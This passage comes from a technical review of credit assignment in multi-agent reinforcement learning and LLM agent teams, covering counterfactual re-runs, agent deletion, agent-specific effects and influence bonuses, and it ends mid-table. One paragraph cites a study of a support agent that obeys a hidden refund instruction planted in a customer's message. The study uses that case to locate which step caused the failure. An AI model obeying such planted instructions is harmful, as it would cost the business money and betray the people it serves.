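Results were similar in two simulated robot tasks with five agents. COSAC learned faster than both shared-credit methods at placing pegs and at balancing blocks on a beam, but when the balancing task included random errors in placement, both shared-credit methods ended with slightly higher rewards than COSAC's 0.977. All methods used settings tuned for COSAC. Across these tests, COSAC's credits were consistently more accurate where the exact values were known, and its teams usually learned faster, but their final rewards were often similar to those of teams that shared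 the reward.

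## Re-running the team from the point of decision

COMA's critic and COSAC's reward model both predict the reward an alternative action would have produced. A team that can return to the point of decision doesn't need this prediction, because it can take the alternative action, finish the run and observe the actual reward. This is rarely possible in the physical world, because nobody can put the robots and the boxes they have moved back exactly where they were. But a language model's input is text, so a saved copy of a team's shared text may be enough to restart the team in the middle of a run.

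*The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a method called C3, short for credit assignment by counterfactual continuation. C3 replaces one message, lets the later agents finish the run, and repeats this enough times to estimate the message's value.

### When a saved text is enough

The trace of a run is the record of what the team wrote and read: the task, the messages, the results of tools, and the choice of which agent acts next. Let $u$ be a decision point, where one agent writes a message $a_u$. Let $\tau_{<u}$ be the trace up to that point, and let $S_u$ be the complete state, meaning everything that influences what happens next. The trace is the state at $u$ if, for every message $a$ to be tested,

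$$P(Y_{>u}, R \mid do(a_u = a), \tau_{<u}) = P(Y_{>u}, R \mid do(a_u = a), S_u)$$

where $Y_{>u}$ is the later messages and $R$ is the final reward. In other words, a restart from the saved text gives every later message and reward the same probability as a restart from the true state. If this condition holds, the average reward after inserting $a$ estimates the effect of an intervention, with no model of the reward and no confounding.

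The teams that Chen and colleagues study meet the condition by construction. In the smallest team, a Reasoner reads a mathematics problem and writes a plan, and an Actor reads both and writes the solution. A program builds each agent's input by pasting the problem and the earlier messages into a fixed template, so only the problem and those messages need to be restored.

Teams that use tools or keep memories need more care. Chen and colleagues distinguish three cases:

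| Case | Example | Effect on a re-run |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded | The trace contains a tool's output, and the restart restores it | Unbiased |
| Resampled | A search tool returns its results in random order, and the re-run draws a new order from the same distribution | Unbiased, but noisier |
| Hidden | One agent changed a file, and neither the change nor the file is in the trace | No guarantee |

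They treat any system as having hidden state unless someone can show that it is recorded or resampled.

Coding agents often have hidden state. Suppose one agent deletes a configuration file and a teammate then runs the tests. Restoring their conversation to a point before the deletion does not restore the file, so the tests could fail in the re-run regardless of the new message. In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) restored such state by starting each re-run in a fresh container, an isolated copy of the computer system, and executing all earlier commands again. Of 11,702 repeated commands, 99.99% ended with the same return code as before.

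This repair works because the commands behave the same way each time and affect only the container. It would not work for an agent that sends refunds to customers. A re-run could send the money twice, or the payment system could reply that it has already paid, which would change what the later agents read. Liu and Li (2026) note in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* that irreversible operations and changing external services call for environment snapshots and saved random seeds, which a text history does not supply.

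Piecing together old logs is not a substitute for a re-run. Gonuguntla switched coding agents from one model to another partway through a task and tried to predict the outcome from the new model's own earlier attempt at the same task. The prediction was wrong in all five cases where either it or the actual outcome was a success, while always predicting failure would have been right in two of them. Five cases is a small sample, but the reason for the errors is general. After an early switch, about three quarters of the runs departed from the original log at the next action, so most of the logged responses were to situations that no longer occurred.

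Even a complete text may not restore a language model exactly. While it writes, a model stores intermediate numerical results, and recomputing them from the saved text can give slightly different values. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (Matteson, 2026) measured the effect on credit for single tokens (words or parts of words) at points where the model could easily have chosen another. Restarting from text changed the credit 14 to 28 percentage points more often than restoring the stored numbers did. Two exact restorations also disagreed on 9% to 23% of estimates, so a single re-run is unreliable either way. Chen and colleagues describe the disturbance from re-reading the text as close to zero on average. If so, it mostly adds noise to C3, and averaging over several re-runs reduces that noise.

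### How C3 calculates credit

C3 estimates the same credit as COSAC, $A(u) = E[R \mid h_u, a_u] - E[R \mid h_u]$, where $h_u$ is the text that the agent reads. The procedure is:

1. Freeze a copy of the current policies, run the team, and save the trace before each decision.
2. At a decision point, have the agent write $n$ alternative messages in response to the same text.
3. For each alternative $a_j$, restore the trace, insert the message, and let the later agents finish the run $c$ times. Call the average final reward $\hat Q_j$.
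4. Subtract the average reward of the other alternatives:

$$\hat A_j = \hat Q_j - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k\neq j}\hat Q_k$$

5. Use $\hat A_j$ as the credit in an ordinary policy gradient update.

If some alternatives get more continuations than others, the average in step 4 weights them accordingly.

Take the attack example with the agents moving in the order 1, 2, 3. The team scores if agents 1 and 2 both attack, and agent 2 attacks half the time whatever it sees. Agent 1 draws four alternatives, and the team continues each one four times:

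| Agent 1's alternative | Wins in 4 continuations | Average reward | Average of the other alternatives | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 3 | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.67 |
| Attacks | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Holds back | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | −0.33 |
| Holds back | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | −0.33 |

The exact credits are 0.25 for attacking and −0.25 for holding back. The two attacks are the same action and got different credits only because agent 2 happened to attack more often in the continuations of one of them.

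Errors like these average out because the expected value of $\hat Q_j$ is the true value of the alternative. The other alternatives all come from the same policy, so the expected value of their average is $E[R \mid h_u]$. The difference between $\hat Q_j$ and that average is therefore $A(u)$ on average, and no critic or reward model introduces bias. This proof requires that the alternatives and continuations are independent and that the number of continuations does not depend on the results. Giving extra continuations to alternatives that start well would break the second requirement.

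The baseline for each alternative message leaves out that message's own reward, because a good message would otherwise raise the baseline it is compared with. If every alternative has the same number of continuations, including its own reward would shrink every credit by a quarter when there are four alternatives and by half when there are two.

C3's credit, like COMA's advantage, is the average effect of an intervention rather than a strict counterfactual, because the later agents make new random choices in each continuation.

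C3 also has a more practical limit, because it compares only messages that the agent might write. In the planner-and-reasoner pair described earlier, the reasoning agent had learned to return blanks. If all of its alternatives are blank, C3 correctly finds no difference between them, but this gives the agent no incentive to write something useful. So overlap is still necessary, even though C3 can run any message it is given.

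### How many re-runs are enough

The noise in a credit has two sources, the alternative's own continuations and those of the alternatives it is compared with. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the final reward after a given message, assumed equal for all alternatives, and let $B = nc$ be the total number of continuations at the decision point. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat A_j) = \frac{\sigma^2}{c} + \frac{\sigma^2}{(n-1)c} = \frac{\sigma^2 n^2}{B(n-1)}$$

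For 4 alternatives and 16 continuations, this variance is $\sigma^2/4 + \sigma^2/12 = \sigma^2/3$. If the reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability, $\sigma^2$ is 0.25 and the standard error of a credit is about 0.29. A single credit is therefore a rough estimate, and training relies on averaging many of them.

The same 16 continuations can be divided in other ways:

| Alternatives | Continuations of each | Variance of a credit |
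|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | $0.25\,\sigma^2$ |
| 4 | 4 | $0.33\,\sigma^2$ |
| 8 | 2 | $0.57\,\sigma^2$ |
| 16 | 1 | $1.07\,\sigma^2$ |

Two alternatives give the least noise by this formula, but the formula takes the sampled messages as given. With two alternatives, the baseline is a single other message, so the credit is less accurate if that message happens to be unusually good or bad.

The number of agents does not appear in the formula, though it matters indirectly. If a team can run at most 8 alternatives per problem and has five decision points, an even split gives each point fewer than two, which is too few for a comparison. More agents after the decision can also make the reward more variable, although $\sigma^2$ cannot exceed 0.25 when the reward is 0 or 1.

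Chen and colleagues checked the formula on six workflows with 2 to 10 decision points, and the measured noise was 0.90 to 1.07 times the predicted noise. To measure how reliably C3 ranks the alternatives at the first decision, they split each alternative's four continuations into two pairs, ranked the alternatives separately with each pair, and calculated the rank correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones.

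| Workflow | Reliability | Variance of the alternatives' true values | Noise variance of a 4-run average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-agent chain | 0.64 | 0.077 | 0.023 |
| 2 agents, two turns each | 0.46 | 0.031 | 0.016 |
| Planner, 2 parallel solvers, integrator | 0.28 | 0.025 | 0.033 |
| 3-agent chain | 0.16 | 0.014 | 0.038 |
| 5-agent chain | 0.15 | 0.011 | 0.041 |
| 10-agent chain | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.049 |

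The drop from 0.64 to 0.01 comes mainly from the shrinking differences between the alternatives' true values (third column). From the shortest chain to the longest, these differences shrink to about a twenty-fifth of their size, while the noise roughly doubles. The first agent in the 10-agent chain is a Reader that restates the problem. After nine more agents have worked on the problem, the choice of restatement makes little difference to the result, so the alternatives have almost no differences to rank them by.

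C3 is still unbiased there, but its credits are almost entirely noise. If $S$ is the variance of the true values and $N$ is the noise variance of a four-run average, the expected reliability is $S/(S+2N)$, which is within 0.04 of the measured value for all six workflows. By the same reasoning, the Reader would need about 65 continuations of each alternative in each half, instead of two, to reach a reliability of 0.5. Using those continuations on a later agent would probably be better, although the test covered only opening decisions.

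### Tests against a critic and in training

To find out whether the re-runs are worth the computation, Chen and colleagues compared C3 with a critic that scores each message. They collected 500 decision points from the Reasoner and Actor, with four alternatives at each point and four continuations of each alternative. They trained the critic on 400 points and kept the other 100 for testing. At the test points, they ran 16 new continuations of each alternative as an independent reference.

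| Ranking of the alternatives | Rank correlation with the reference |
|---|---|
| Critic | 0.29 |
| C3, with 4 continuations of each alternative | 0.69 |
| A second reference, with 16 continuations of each alternative | 0.73 |

C3 agreed with the reference almost as well as a second reference did. Training the critic on two and four times as much data did not close the gap. But the critic was a small text encoder trained on a few hundred to a few thousand examples, so a larger one might still do much better. The critic also needs no re-runs at a new decision point, while C3 needs 16.

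The next experiment trained the two agents with C3 and compared it with the shared-credit method MA-GRPO and with MAPPO, which uses a central critic that estimates the value of situations, not individual messages. All three methods got eight final rewards per problem. C3 arranged its eight runs as a tree of two plans with four solutions each. Each plan's four solutions serve both as its continuations and as the alternatives for the Actor. The tree needs 10 messages, while eight separate runs need 16. In the longer of the two training experiments, C3 used 37% fewer training tokens than MAPPO.

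The table shows accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

| Method | Up to 512 tokens per message | Up to 2,048 tokens per message |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 88.5% |
| MAPPO | 69.3% | 88.9% |
| MA-GRPO | 74.5% | 89.0% |
| C3 | 82.8% | 89.5% |

With the short limit, C3 led MA-GRPO by 8.3 points, and the lead was consistent across five training runs. With the longer limit, the lead was half a point, based on one training run per method. MA-GRPO's score there comes from a version saved before its training broke down, after which it scored 1.9%. The untrained team with the longer limit did better than any trained team with the short one. A large part of C3's lead may therefore come from teaching the agents to finish within 512 tokens, which is a useful skill but doesn't make them better at mathematics. On AMC23, a smaller and harder set, C3 kept a clearer lead with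 the longer limit, scoring 81.1% compared with 78.3% for MAPPO.

### Deleting an agent instead of changing its message

A cheaper kind of re-run removes an agent and lets the rest of the team work without it. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, use this in CCPO. Their team has a Thinker that writes out some reasoning and a Solver that reads it and answers. To credit the Thinker, they have the Solver answer the same question alone and subtract:

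$$\Delta_{\text{Thinker}} = R_{\text{team}} - R_{\text{Solver alone}}$$

This is a difference reward whose default action is silence. The Solver has no such counterfactual because without it there is no answer to score. Its credit therefore combines the team's result with its own result alone.

Deletion measures the value of having the agent in the team, which is different from the value of what it wrote. Suppose the Solver succeeds 50% of the time alone and 80% of the time with a typical message from the Thinker. A poor message that leads to 70% success gets an average credit of 0.2 from CCPO, because it is better than no message. C3 gives it −0.1, because it is worse than what the Thinker usually writes. Now suppose a typical message from the Thinker lowers the Solver's success rate to 40%. A message that leads to 45% gets −0.05 from CCPO and 0.05 from C3. We can tell only from CCPO's figure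 that the team would do better without the Thinker.

At any one decision point, the two credits differ by the same amount for every message, 0.3 in the first case. Chen and colleagues call this difference a bias and prove that more re-runs do not reduce it. It does not change the ranking of the messages, but it distorts comparisons between agents or between problems. The Solver's solo result does not depend on what the Thinker wrote, so by the baseline argument in the previous section, subtracting it leaves the Thinker's expected update unchanged, at least before CCPO rescales the credits. The bias does add noise to training. In the first case even poor messages get positive credit, and the Thinker learns to avoid them only because better messages get more.

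Chen and colleagues measured the difference at 150 decision points of a three-agent team by deleting the Reasoner's message. At the 52 points where the message strongly influenced the final answer and the alternatives differed in value, the difference averaged 0.02, but its average absolute value was 0.20. Part of the 0.20 must be sampling noise, since each estimate came from a limited number of runs.

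CCPO's own results are mixed. The table compares it with a shared reward for four base models, using the same training algorithm.

| Base model | MATH500: shared reward | MATH500: CCPO | AMC23: shared reward | AMC23: CCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.0% | 61.0% | 20.0% | 35.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.8% | 53.4% | 25.0% | 35.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.4% | 77.6% | 57.5% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 78.0% | 79.4% | 42.5% | 52.5% |

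CCPO scored 1 to 2.2 points higher than the shared reward on MATH500 every time. The differences on AMC23 are larger but less informative, because each problem in that small set is worth 2.5 points. Each figure comes from a single run, and CCPO used more computation than the shared reward. But with a different training algorithm and another 7B model, CCPO scored lower than the shared reward on MATH500, at 84.4% compared with 87.0%.

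Li and colleagues also removed the Thinker from three trained teams, and accuracy on MATH500 fell by 4.6, 1.4 and 1.6 points. Deletion is the right test here because a developer deciding whether to pay for a second model needs to know how much the team gains from having it.

### The price of a reward call

C3 needs a new final reward for every continuation, whereas COSAC scores its continuations with a fitted reward model. This puts C3 at a large disadvantage when the methods are allowed the same number of reward calls. *COSAC* reports that in the artificial games with known credits, C3's mean regret with ten agents was 0.273, compared with 0.102 for COSAC and 0.125 for MA-GRPO. With two agents, C3's mean regret was 0.244, still about twice that of the other two methods.

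C3 did worse mainly because it made fewer training updates. A longer team has more decisions to re-run and more agents to run after each, so the number of agent runs in a round of training grows with the square of the team's size. In the two-agent even-odd game, C3 could make only 12 updates, while the other methods made 60. Although C3's credit estimates are unbiased, its regret there was 0.274, higher even than the 0.144 of COSAC without pair terms.

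These tests counted separate re-runs at every agent toward C3's total, on top of the original runs. C3's own training experiment instead used a tree that reused the same eight rewards for both agents, so C3 needed no more reward calls than its competitors. This difference explains part of the disagreement between the two sets of results, but the tree is only practical for small teams. With two alternatives at each of ten agents, a full tree would need $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ final rewards per problem.

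The choice between C3 and COSAC depends on how much time or effort it takes to obtain a reward compared with generating the text that leads up to it. With four agents, 12 runs per round and four continuations at each decision, C3 needs $12 \times 4 \times 4 = 192$ extra rewards per round. If the reward is a comparison between the final answer and a stored solution, those 192 checks take almost no time. COSAC would still have to generate much the same continuations, and it would replace a correct reward with an approximation. If a person needs five minutes to judge each result, the 192 rewards take 16 hours, and COSAC is the better choice as long as its reward model includes the interactions that matter. A slow test suite or a trial with real robots falls somewhere between these cases.

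### Finding the agent that caused a failure

Developers can use the same re-runs on a finished system to find out which step made a run fail. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, describes a support agent that reads a customer's message containing a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. Shah's method redraws one step at a time from the same policy, re-runs the steps that follow, and measures how often the failure recurs.

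Comparing these re-runs with the original failure can put blame on a harmless step. Suppose the agent decides to refund in only 30% of re-runs. Redrawing the decision then lowers the failure rate from 100% to 30%. But redrawing the harmless order lookup does the same, because the decision comes afterwards and gets redrawn too. Shah therefore blames the latest step whose redrawing still makes a clear difference, which here is the decision. C3 avoids the problem by comparing re-runs with each other. All versions of the lookup would have the same expected result, so they would get zero credit. Shah tested the method on artificial examples with known causes and on simulated tools, and left out real tools with side effects.

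*CausalFlow* (2026) replaces a step with a corrected version rather than resampling it at random. It then executes the later steps if a program such as a Python interpreter can run them. Otherwise, it has a model predict the outcome, which brings back the risk of a wrong prediction.

*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to guess where a failed run went wrong, edits the plan or instruction at that point, and runs the team again from there. The edits turned 18% of failures into successes on one set of tasks, 28% on another, and 49% on mathematics problems with a different agent system. Several different edits could each repair the same failure, so a successful repair shows one place where the run could be fixed but does not prove that the agent at that step was the only one responsible.

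## Effects that pass through other agents

C3's credit for a message includes everything that later agents did in response to it. Sometimes that response is the whole effect. In the attack example, suppose the reward depends on agents 2 and 3 instead of agents 1 and 2, so that $R := A_2A_3$, while agent 3 still copies agent 1. Forcing agent 1 to attack instead of holding back still raises the expected reward from 0 to 0.5, but now only because agent 3 copies the attack.

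Causal inference separates the two routes with direct and indirect effects. Let $R_{a,M_b}$ be the reward when agent 1 takes action $a$ while its teammates respond as if it had taken action $b$. With 1 for attacking and 0 for holding back, the effects are

$$\text{total} = E[R_{1,M_1}] - E[R_{0,M_0}]$$

$$\text{direct} = E[R_{1,M_0}] - E[R_{0,M_0}], \qquad \text{indirect} = E[R_{0,M_1}] - E[R_{0,M_0}]$$

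The direct effect changes agent 1's action and leaves the teammates' responses alone. The indirect effect changes only the responses.

| Reward rule | Total effect of agent 1's attack | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A_1A_2$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| $A_2A_3$ | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| $A_1A_3$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the team needs both agent 1's attack and agent 3's copy of it, so changing either one alone has no effect. Direct and indirect effects therefore need not add up to the total effect.

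The first two rows also show that the split between direct and indirect effects is harder to estimate than the total effect. If agent 3 always copies, an analyst cannot distinguish these two rules from recorded play. Both give the same total, but the effect is entirely direct under one and entirely indirect under the other.

An agent learning what to do needs only the total effect of its actions. COSAC, for example, calculates a direct and an indirect term but trains on their sum. A difference reward that holds the teammates' actions fixed measures only the direct effect, so it would give agent 1 no credit under the rule $A_2A_3$. Separating the two effects matters most to someone who wants to know why an action worked, or how much blame an agent deserves for a failure.

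### Agent-specific effects

Triantafyllou and colleagues introduced agent-specific effects to measure the part of an effect that passes through a chosen set of agents. Their main example is the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An AI system suggests a treatment at each step, and a clinician accepts or overrides it. Suppose a patient died who would have survived if the AI system had made a different suggestion. That suggestion may have been a better treatment, or it may have been so odd that the clinician would have overridden it. Only the first case would count against the AI system's original choice.

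To separate these cases, the method compares three runs of the same episode, all with the same luck:

1. The original run is what happened.
2. In the changed run, the agent takes the alternative action and everyone responds naturally.
3. In the mixed run, the agent takes its original action again. From the next step on, the chosen agents do what they did in the changed run, and all others do what they did in the original run.

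The agent-specific effect is the difference in outcome between the mixed run and the original run. Let $\tau$ be the recorded episode, $a$ the alternative action of agent $i$ at step $t$, $N$ the set of chosen agents and $y$ an outcome such as survival. The counterfactual agent-specific effect is

$$\text{cf-ASE}^{N}_{a}(y\mid\tau) = P\bigl(Y_I = y \mid \tau\bigr) - P(Y = y\mid\tau)$$

where $I$ sets every action after step $t$:

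$$A_{j,t'} := \begin{cases} \text{its value under } do(A_{i,t}=a) & \text{if } j\in N\\ \text{its recorded value} & \text{if } j\notin N\end{cases}$$

The last term is 1 if $y$ happened and 0 otherwise. An average version compares two actions over all episodes instead of starting from a recorded episode.

Take an episode under the rule $A_2A_3$ in which all three agents attacked, and ask what would have changed if agent 1 had held back:

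| Run | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | attacks | attacks | attacks | 1 |
| Changed | holds back | attacks | holds back | 0 |
| Mixed, through agent 3 | attacks | attacks | holds back | 0 |
| Mixed, through agent 2 | attacks | attacks | attacks | 1 |

Holding back would have cost the team 1, all of it through agent 3 and none through agent 2.

Simpler definitions, which switch off some arrows in the causal graph, mismeasure the effect through other agents when an episode has several steps. One lets the new suggestion reach the clinician but not the patient. If the clinician ignores the suggestions and looks only at the patient, the measured effect through the clinician is always zero, even though a different treatment would change the patient's condition and therefore the clinician's later decisions. Letting the patient's condition change as well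 causes the opposite error, because the measured effect can then be positive even if the clinician never overrides anything.

### Keeping the luck the same

The mixed run needs the clinician's response to one version of the patient and the outcome for another version, and no log contains both. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that even the average agent-specific effect is not identifiable if the outcome comes more than one step after the action, and experiments would not solve the problem.

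They therefore add an assumption called noise monotonicity. Each variable in the model is a function $f$ of its direct causes and a noise value $u$. The assumption is that the possible values of each variable have a fixed order, and that more noise never moves the variable down this order:

$$u < u' \;\Rightarrow\; f(\text{causes},u) \le f(\text{causes},u')$$

This makes the counterfactual effect identifiable if the order is known and the noise terms are independent of one another. Any Markov decision process can be made to satisfy the assumption by drawing $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and returning the first value in the order at which the cumulative probability reaches $u$. The assumption therefore doesn't restrict observable behaviour, so no data can refute it. In the coin example, the assumption always selects the lottery over the guessing game.

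With more than two possible outcomes, the choice of order matters. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) gives an example with four possible next states, in which an agent took an action and state 2 followed. The table shows where an alternative action would have led under three models that fit the same experiments. The first two use noise monotonicity with different orders, and the figures for the third follow from its definition below.

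| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability after the action taken | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Probability after the alternative | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Counterfactual with order 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Counterfactual with order 1, 2, 4, 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Counterfactual with Gumbel-max | 0 | 0.77 | 0 | 0.23 |

With the order 1, 2, 3, 4, observing state 2 means that $u$ was between 0.25 and 0.5, and the alternative assigns that range to state 3. This is strange because the alternative makes state 3 less likely and leaves state 2 as likely as before. Oberst and Sontag rule out such results with a condition called counterfactual stability, which lets an outcome switch from $i$ to $j$ only if the alternative raises the probability of $j$ by a larger factor than that of $i$. Here, state 2 can switch only to state 4.

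Their Gumbel-max model satisfies this condition. It gives each state its own noise term $G_i$, drawn from a Gumbel distribution, and selects

$$\arg\max_i\,(\log p_i + G_i)$$

This produces state $i$ with probability exactly $p_i$. Calculating a counterfactual means keeping noise terms that are consistent with the observed state and replacing the probabilities. The result looks more sensible than either ordering, but the data don't support it any better than they support the orderings.

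A more cautious approach is to report the range of answers over all causal models that fit the data. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that these ranges are often uninformative. In the four-state example, the counterfactual probability of each of states 2, 3 and 4 could be anything from 0 to 1. The paper narrows the ranges with two further assumptions. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) also allows for transition probabilities that are known only within an interval. For the Gumbel-max model, it finds the lower limit on a state's counterfactual probability by giving that state its lowest possible transition probability and the competing states their highest.

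### Estimation and tests

With noise monotonicity and a chosen order, estimating an agent-specific effect takes five steps:

1. Draw noise values that are consistent with the recorded episode.
2. Use them to play out the changed run, and note what the chosen agents do.
3. Use the same noise values to play out the mixed run.
4. Repeat this many times (100 in the experiments), and calculate how often the outcome $y$ occurs.
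5. Subtract 1 if $y$ is what really happened.

The result is unbiased if the order is correct and the model reproduces the true distribution of play.

Triantafyllou and colleagues tested the effect of using a wrong order for the moves up, down and straight, using the six agents that spread out over a network of nodes. They selected 854 alternative actions from 500 failed episodes, each with at least a 0.75 probability of turning failure into success. A wrong order could greatly increase the error, but the error stayed fairly low when they used the exact reverse of the correct order. Reversing the order and replacing every $u$ with $1-u$ gives the same counterfactuals, so only sampling error should remain.

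In the sepsis simulator, the AI system chose among eight treatments, and the team succeeded if the patient survived 20 rounds or went home earlier. A trust parameter set how often the simulated clinician accepted the system's suggestions. The researchers analysed 9,197 alternative actions that would have had at least a 0.8 probability of preventing a failure. At a trust level of 0.6, nearly 40% of the AI system's actions in this group had an effect of more than 0.75 through the clinician. So even when the clinician was fairly trusting, most of the effect of a different suggestion often passed through the clinician. The 40% figure does not describe typical suggestions, because these actions came from failed episodes and had large total effects.

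The average effect through the clinician fell as trust rose, and reached zero when the clinician accepted everything, although a path-specific measure still gave a positive effect in that case. The true order of the patient's states is unknown in this simulator, but the same trends appeared with five other randomly chosen sets of orders. This suggests that the average trends are not sensitive to the chosen order, but a different order could still completely change the answer for a single patient, as in the four-state example.

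### Through the agents or through the state

An action also affects the outcome by changing the environment. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, divide an action's total effect between these two routes:

$$\text{total effect} = \text{effect through all agents} - \text{reverse effect through the state}$$

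The effect through all agents is the agent-specific effect when the chosen set contains every agent, so it includes the later actions of the agent whose action changed. The reverse effect is the change in outcome when we start from the changed run, keep everyone's new actions, and undo only what the alternative action did to the environment.

The rule $A_1A_3$ shows why one term has to run in reverse. If agent 3 attacks while agent 1 holds back, the reward doesn't change, so the effect through other agents is 0. If both attack and we then undo agent 1's attack, the reward falls by 1. The total is $0 - (-1) = 1$, which is correct. We could also start with the direct effect, which is 0 too, and then undo agent 3's response. The total is again $0 - (-1) = 1$, but all the credit now goes through other agents. The formula is exact either way, so how it assigns joint effects is a convention.

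In one simulated sepsis case, the clinician followed the AI system's advice at step 10 and the treatment later failed. Giving vasopressors, which raise blood pressure, instead of mechanical ventilation would have led to success with probability 0.82. Of this effect, 0.374 passed through later decisions by the clinician and the AI system, and 0.446 through the patient's condition. The researchers use the Shapley value to divide the agents' part between them, because the effects measured through each agent separately do not add up to the effect through both. They suggest that the clinician might bear 73.5% of the blame for the action. The remaining 26.5% passed through the AI system's later recommendations, which the clinician may have had no way to foresee.

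They divide the state's part according to uncertainty. A state gets a large share if knowing how chance played out there would make the effect much easier to predict. In this case, the patient's condition at step 13 got almost all of the state's part. Because the shares depend on uncertainty, the method cannot divide the state's part in an environment without randomness.

The second test used a grid world with a language model in the team. A Llama 2 model acted as planner and told two trained actors which objects to pick up and where to deliver them. Coloured squares on the way carried random penalties, which were much smaller for an actor carrying an object of the same colour. In the original run, both actors delivered pink objects. The researchers then changed what actor 2 picked up, either by forcing its action or by changing the planner's instruction:

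| Run | Delivery rewards | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 360 | 183.2 |
| Actor 2 picks up the green object against instructions | 330 | 199.0 |
| Planner tells actor 2 to pick up the green object | 330 | 209.0 |

The two changes have the same expected effect, and the 10-point difference between these sample runs comes from random penalties. In both, actor 2 gave up 30 points at delivery but lost fewer points on the way.

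The effects of the two changes divide differently, however. When the researchers changed the planner's instruction, the whole effect passed through actor 2, because the planner cannot act on the environment directly. When they forced the pickup itself, part of the effect came from actor 2's new route and part from its new load. The four green squares on the new route would have taken away 160 points on average with a pink object, compared with 40 with a green one. The new route alone would therefore have caused a large loss, but the new load more than offset it. Because the two parts have opposite signs, they cannot be treated as percentages of the total.

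After the forced pickup, the planner also sent actor 2 to a different delivery point. The planner still got a share of zero, because the mixed run copies actor 2's new moves directly, so the new instruction has no further effect. This kind of share measures only the last step, in which the agents' actions affect the environment. To train the planner, a developer would need the total effect of its instruction.

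The estimates matched the exact values in the grid world to within their standard errors, but the researchers had designed the random penalties to satisfy noise monotonicity. In the sepsis simulator, results were again similar with five other sets of orders. The language model took up more than 90% of the time needed to sample a run in the grid world, so the method would be slow for teams made up entirely of language models.

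### Influence as a training bonus

Other researchers had already used influence on teammates as a reward in its own right. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave agent $k$ the reward $\alpha e_k + \beta c_k$. Here $e_k$ is its reward from the game, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights, and $c_k$ is the influence bonus:

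$$c_k = \sum_{j\neq k} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Bigl[\,p(a_j\mid a_k,s_j)\;\Big\|\;\sum_{b}p(a_j\mid b,s_j)\,p(b\mid s_j)\Bigr]$$

The first distribution is how agent $j$ responds to what agent $k$ did, given $j$'s observation $s_j$. The second is how $j$ responds on average over the actions $k$ might have taken. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart the two distributions are and is 0 if they are the same. On average, the bonus equals the mutual information between the two agents' actions. In the attack example, agent 3 always copies agent 1 and attacks half the time overall, so agent 1 gets a bonus of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ whichever action it takes.

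The test games were Cleanup, where apples grow only if some agents clean a river, and Harvest, where agents can exhaust the supply of apples. Each agent has its own reward, so the difficulty is selfishness rather than a shared reward. In both games, agents with the bonus eventually collected significantly more in total than agents without it. In one Cleanup run, an influential agent stood still unless it was chasing an apple, so its movement signaled the presence of apples that a teammate could not see.

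The researchers then gave the agents a channel for sending symbols and applied the bonus to the messages. In Cleanup, training worked best when the sender learned its messages from the influence bonus alone. The more messages influenced an agent, the more reward it tended to earn, with correlations of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. In a third version, each agent learned to predict its teammates' actions and calculated its own bonus, which removed the need for central training. Agents received the bonus only for influencing teammates they could see, because they predicted those teammates' actions more accurately. This restriction may have encouraged agents to stay close together.

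Later work moved from influencing teammates to rewarding them. In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020), agents learn to give each other rewards, and in Cleanup an agent picking apples learned to reward a teammate for cleaning the river. The paper also compares published results for the original five-agent Cleanup map. The basic influence bonus reached a score of about 200 after 300 million steps, while an older method that penalises inequality reached about 250 in roughly half as many. The learned rewards beat the inequality method in the paper's own experiments, but the paper did not test them directly against the influence bonus.

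Liu and colleagues define lazy agents by their lack of effect on external states, and they turned that definition into two bonuses, one for individual diligence and one for collaborative diligence. Both use a learned model of how the external states change to compare the agents' actual actions with alternatives. The researchers report state-of-the-art results on sparse-reward versions of StarCraft and simulated football. A team might learn nothing for a long time when rewards are sparse, so a bonus that gets agents to try things makes sense. But the bonus rewards change of any kind, so it could also reward harmful changes, such as a warehouse robot knocking boxes off shelves.

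### Why influence is not contribution

An agent's influence bonus depends on how much its teammates change their behaviour in response to it, not on the team's reward. Under the original rule $A_1A_2$, agent 1 gets a bonus because agent 3 copies it, even though the copying doesn't help the team score. Agent 2 gets no bonus because no other agent reacts to it, even though the team cannot score without its attack.

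The bonus can also pay an agent to do harm. Suppose the team scores when agents 2 and 3 both attack, and agent 2 attacks half of the time. Agent 1 can stay silent or shout. Agent 3 attacks 90% of the time after silence and 10% of the time after a shout. If agent 1 currently shouts in 10% of episodes, its choices compare as follows:

| Agent 1's choice | Expected team reward | Influence bonus |
|---|---|---|
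| Stays silent | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| Shouts | 0.05 | 1.24 |

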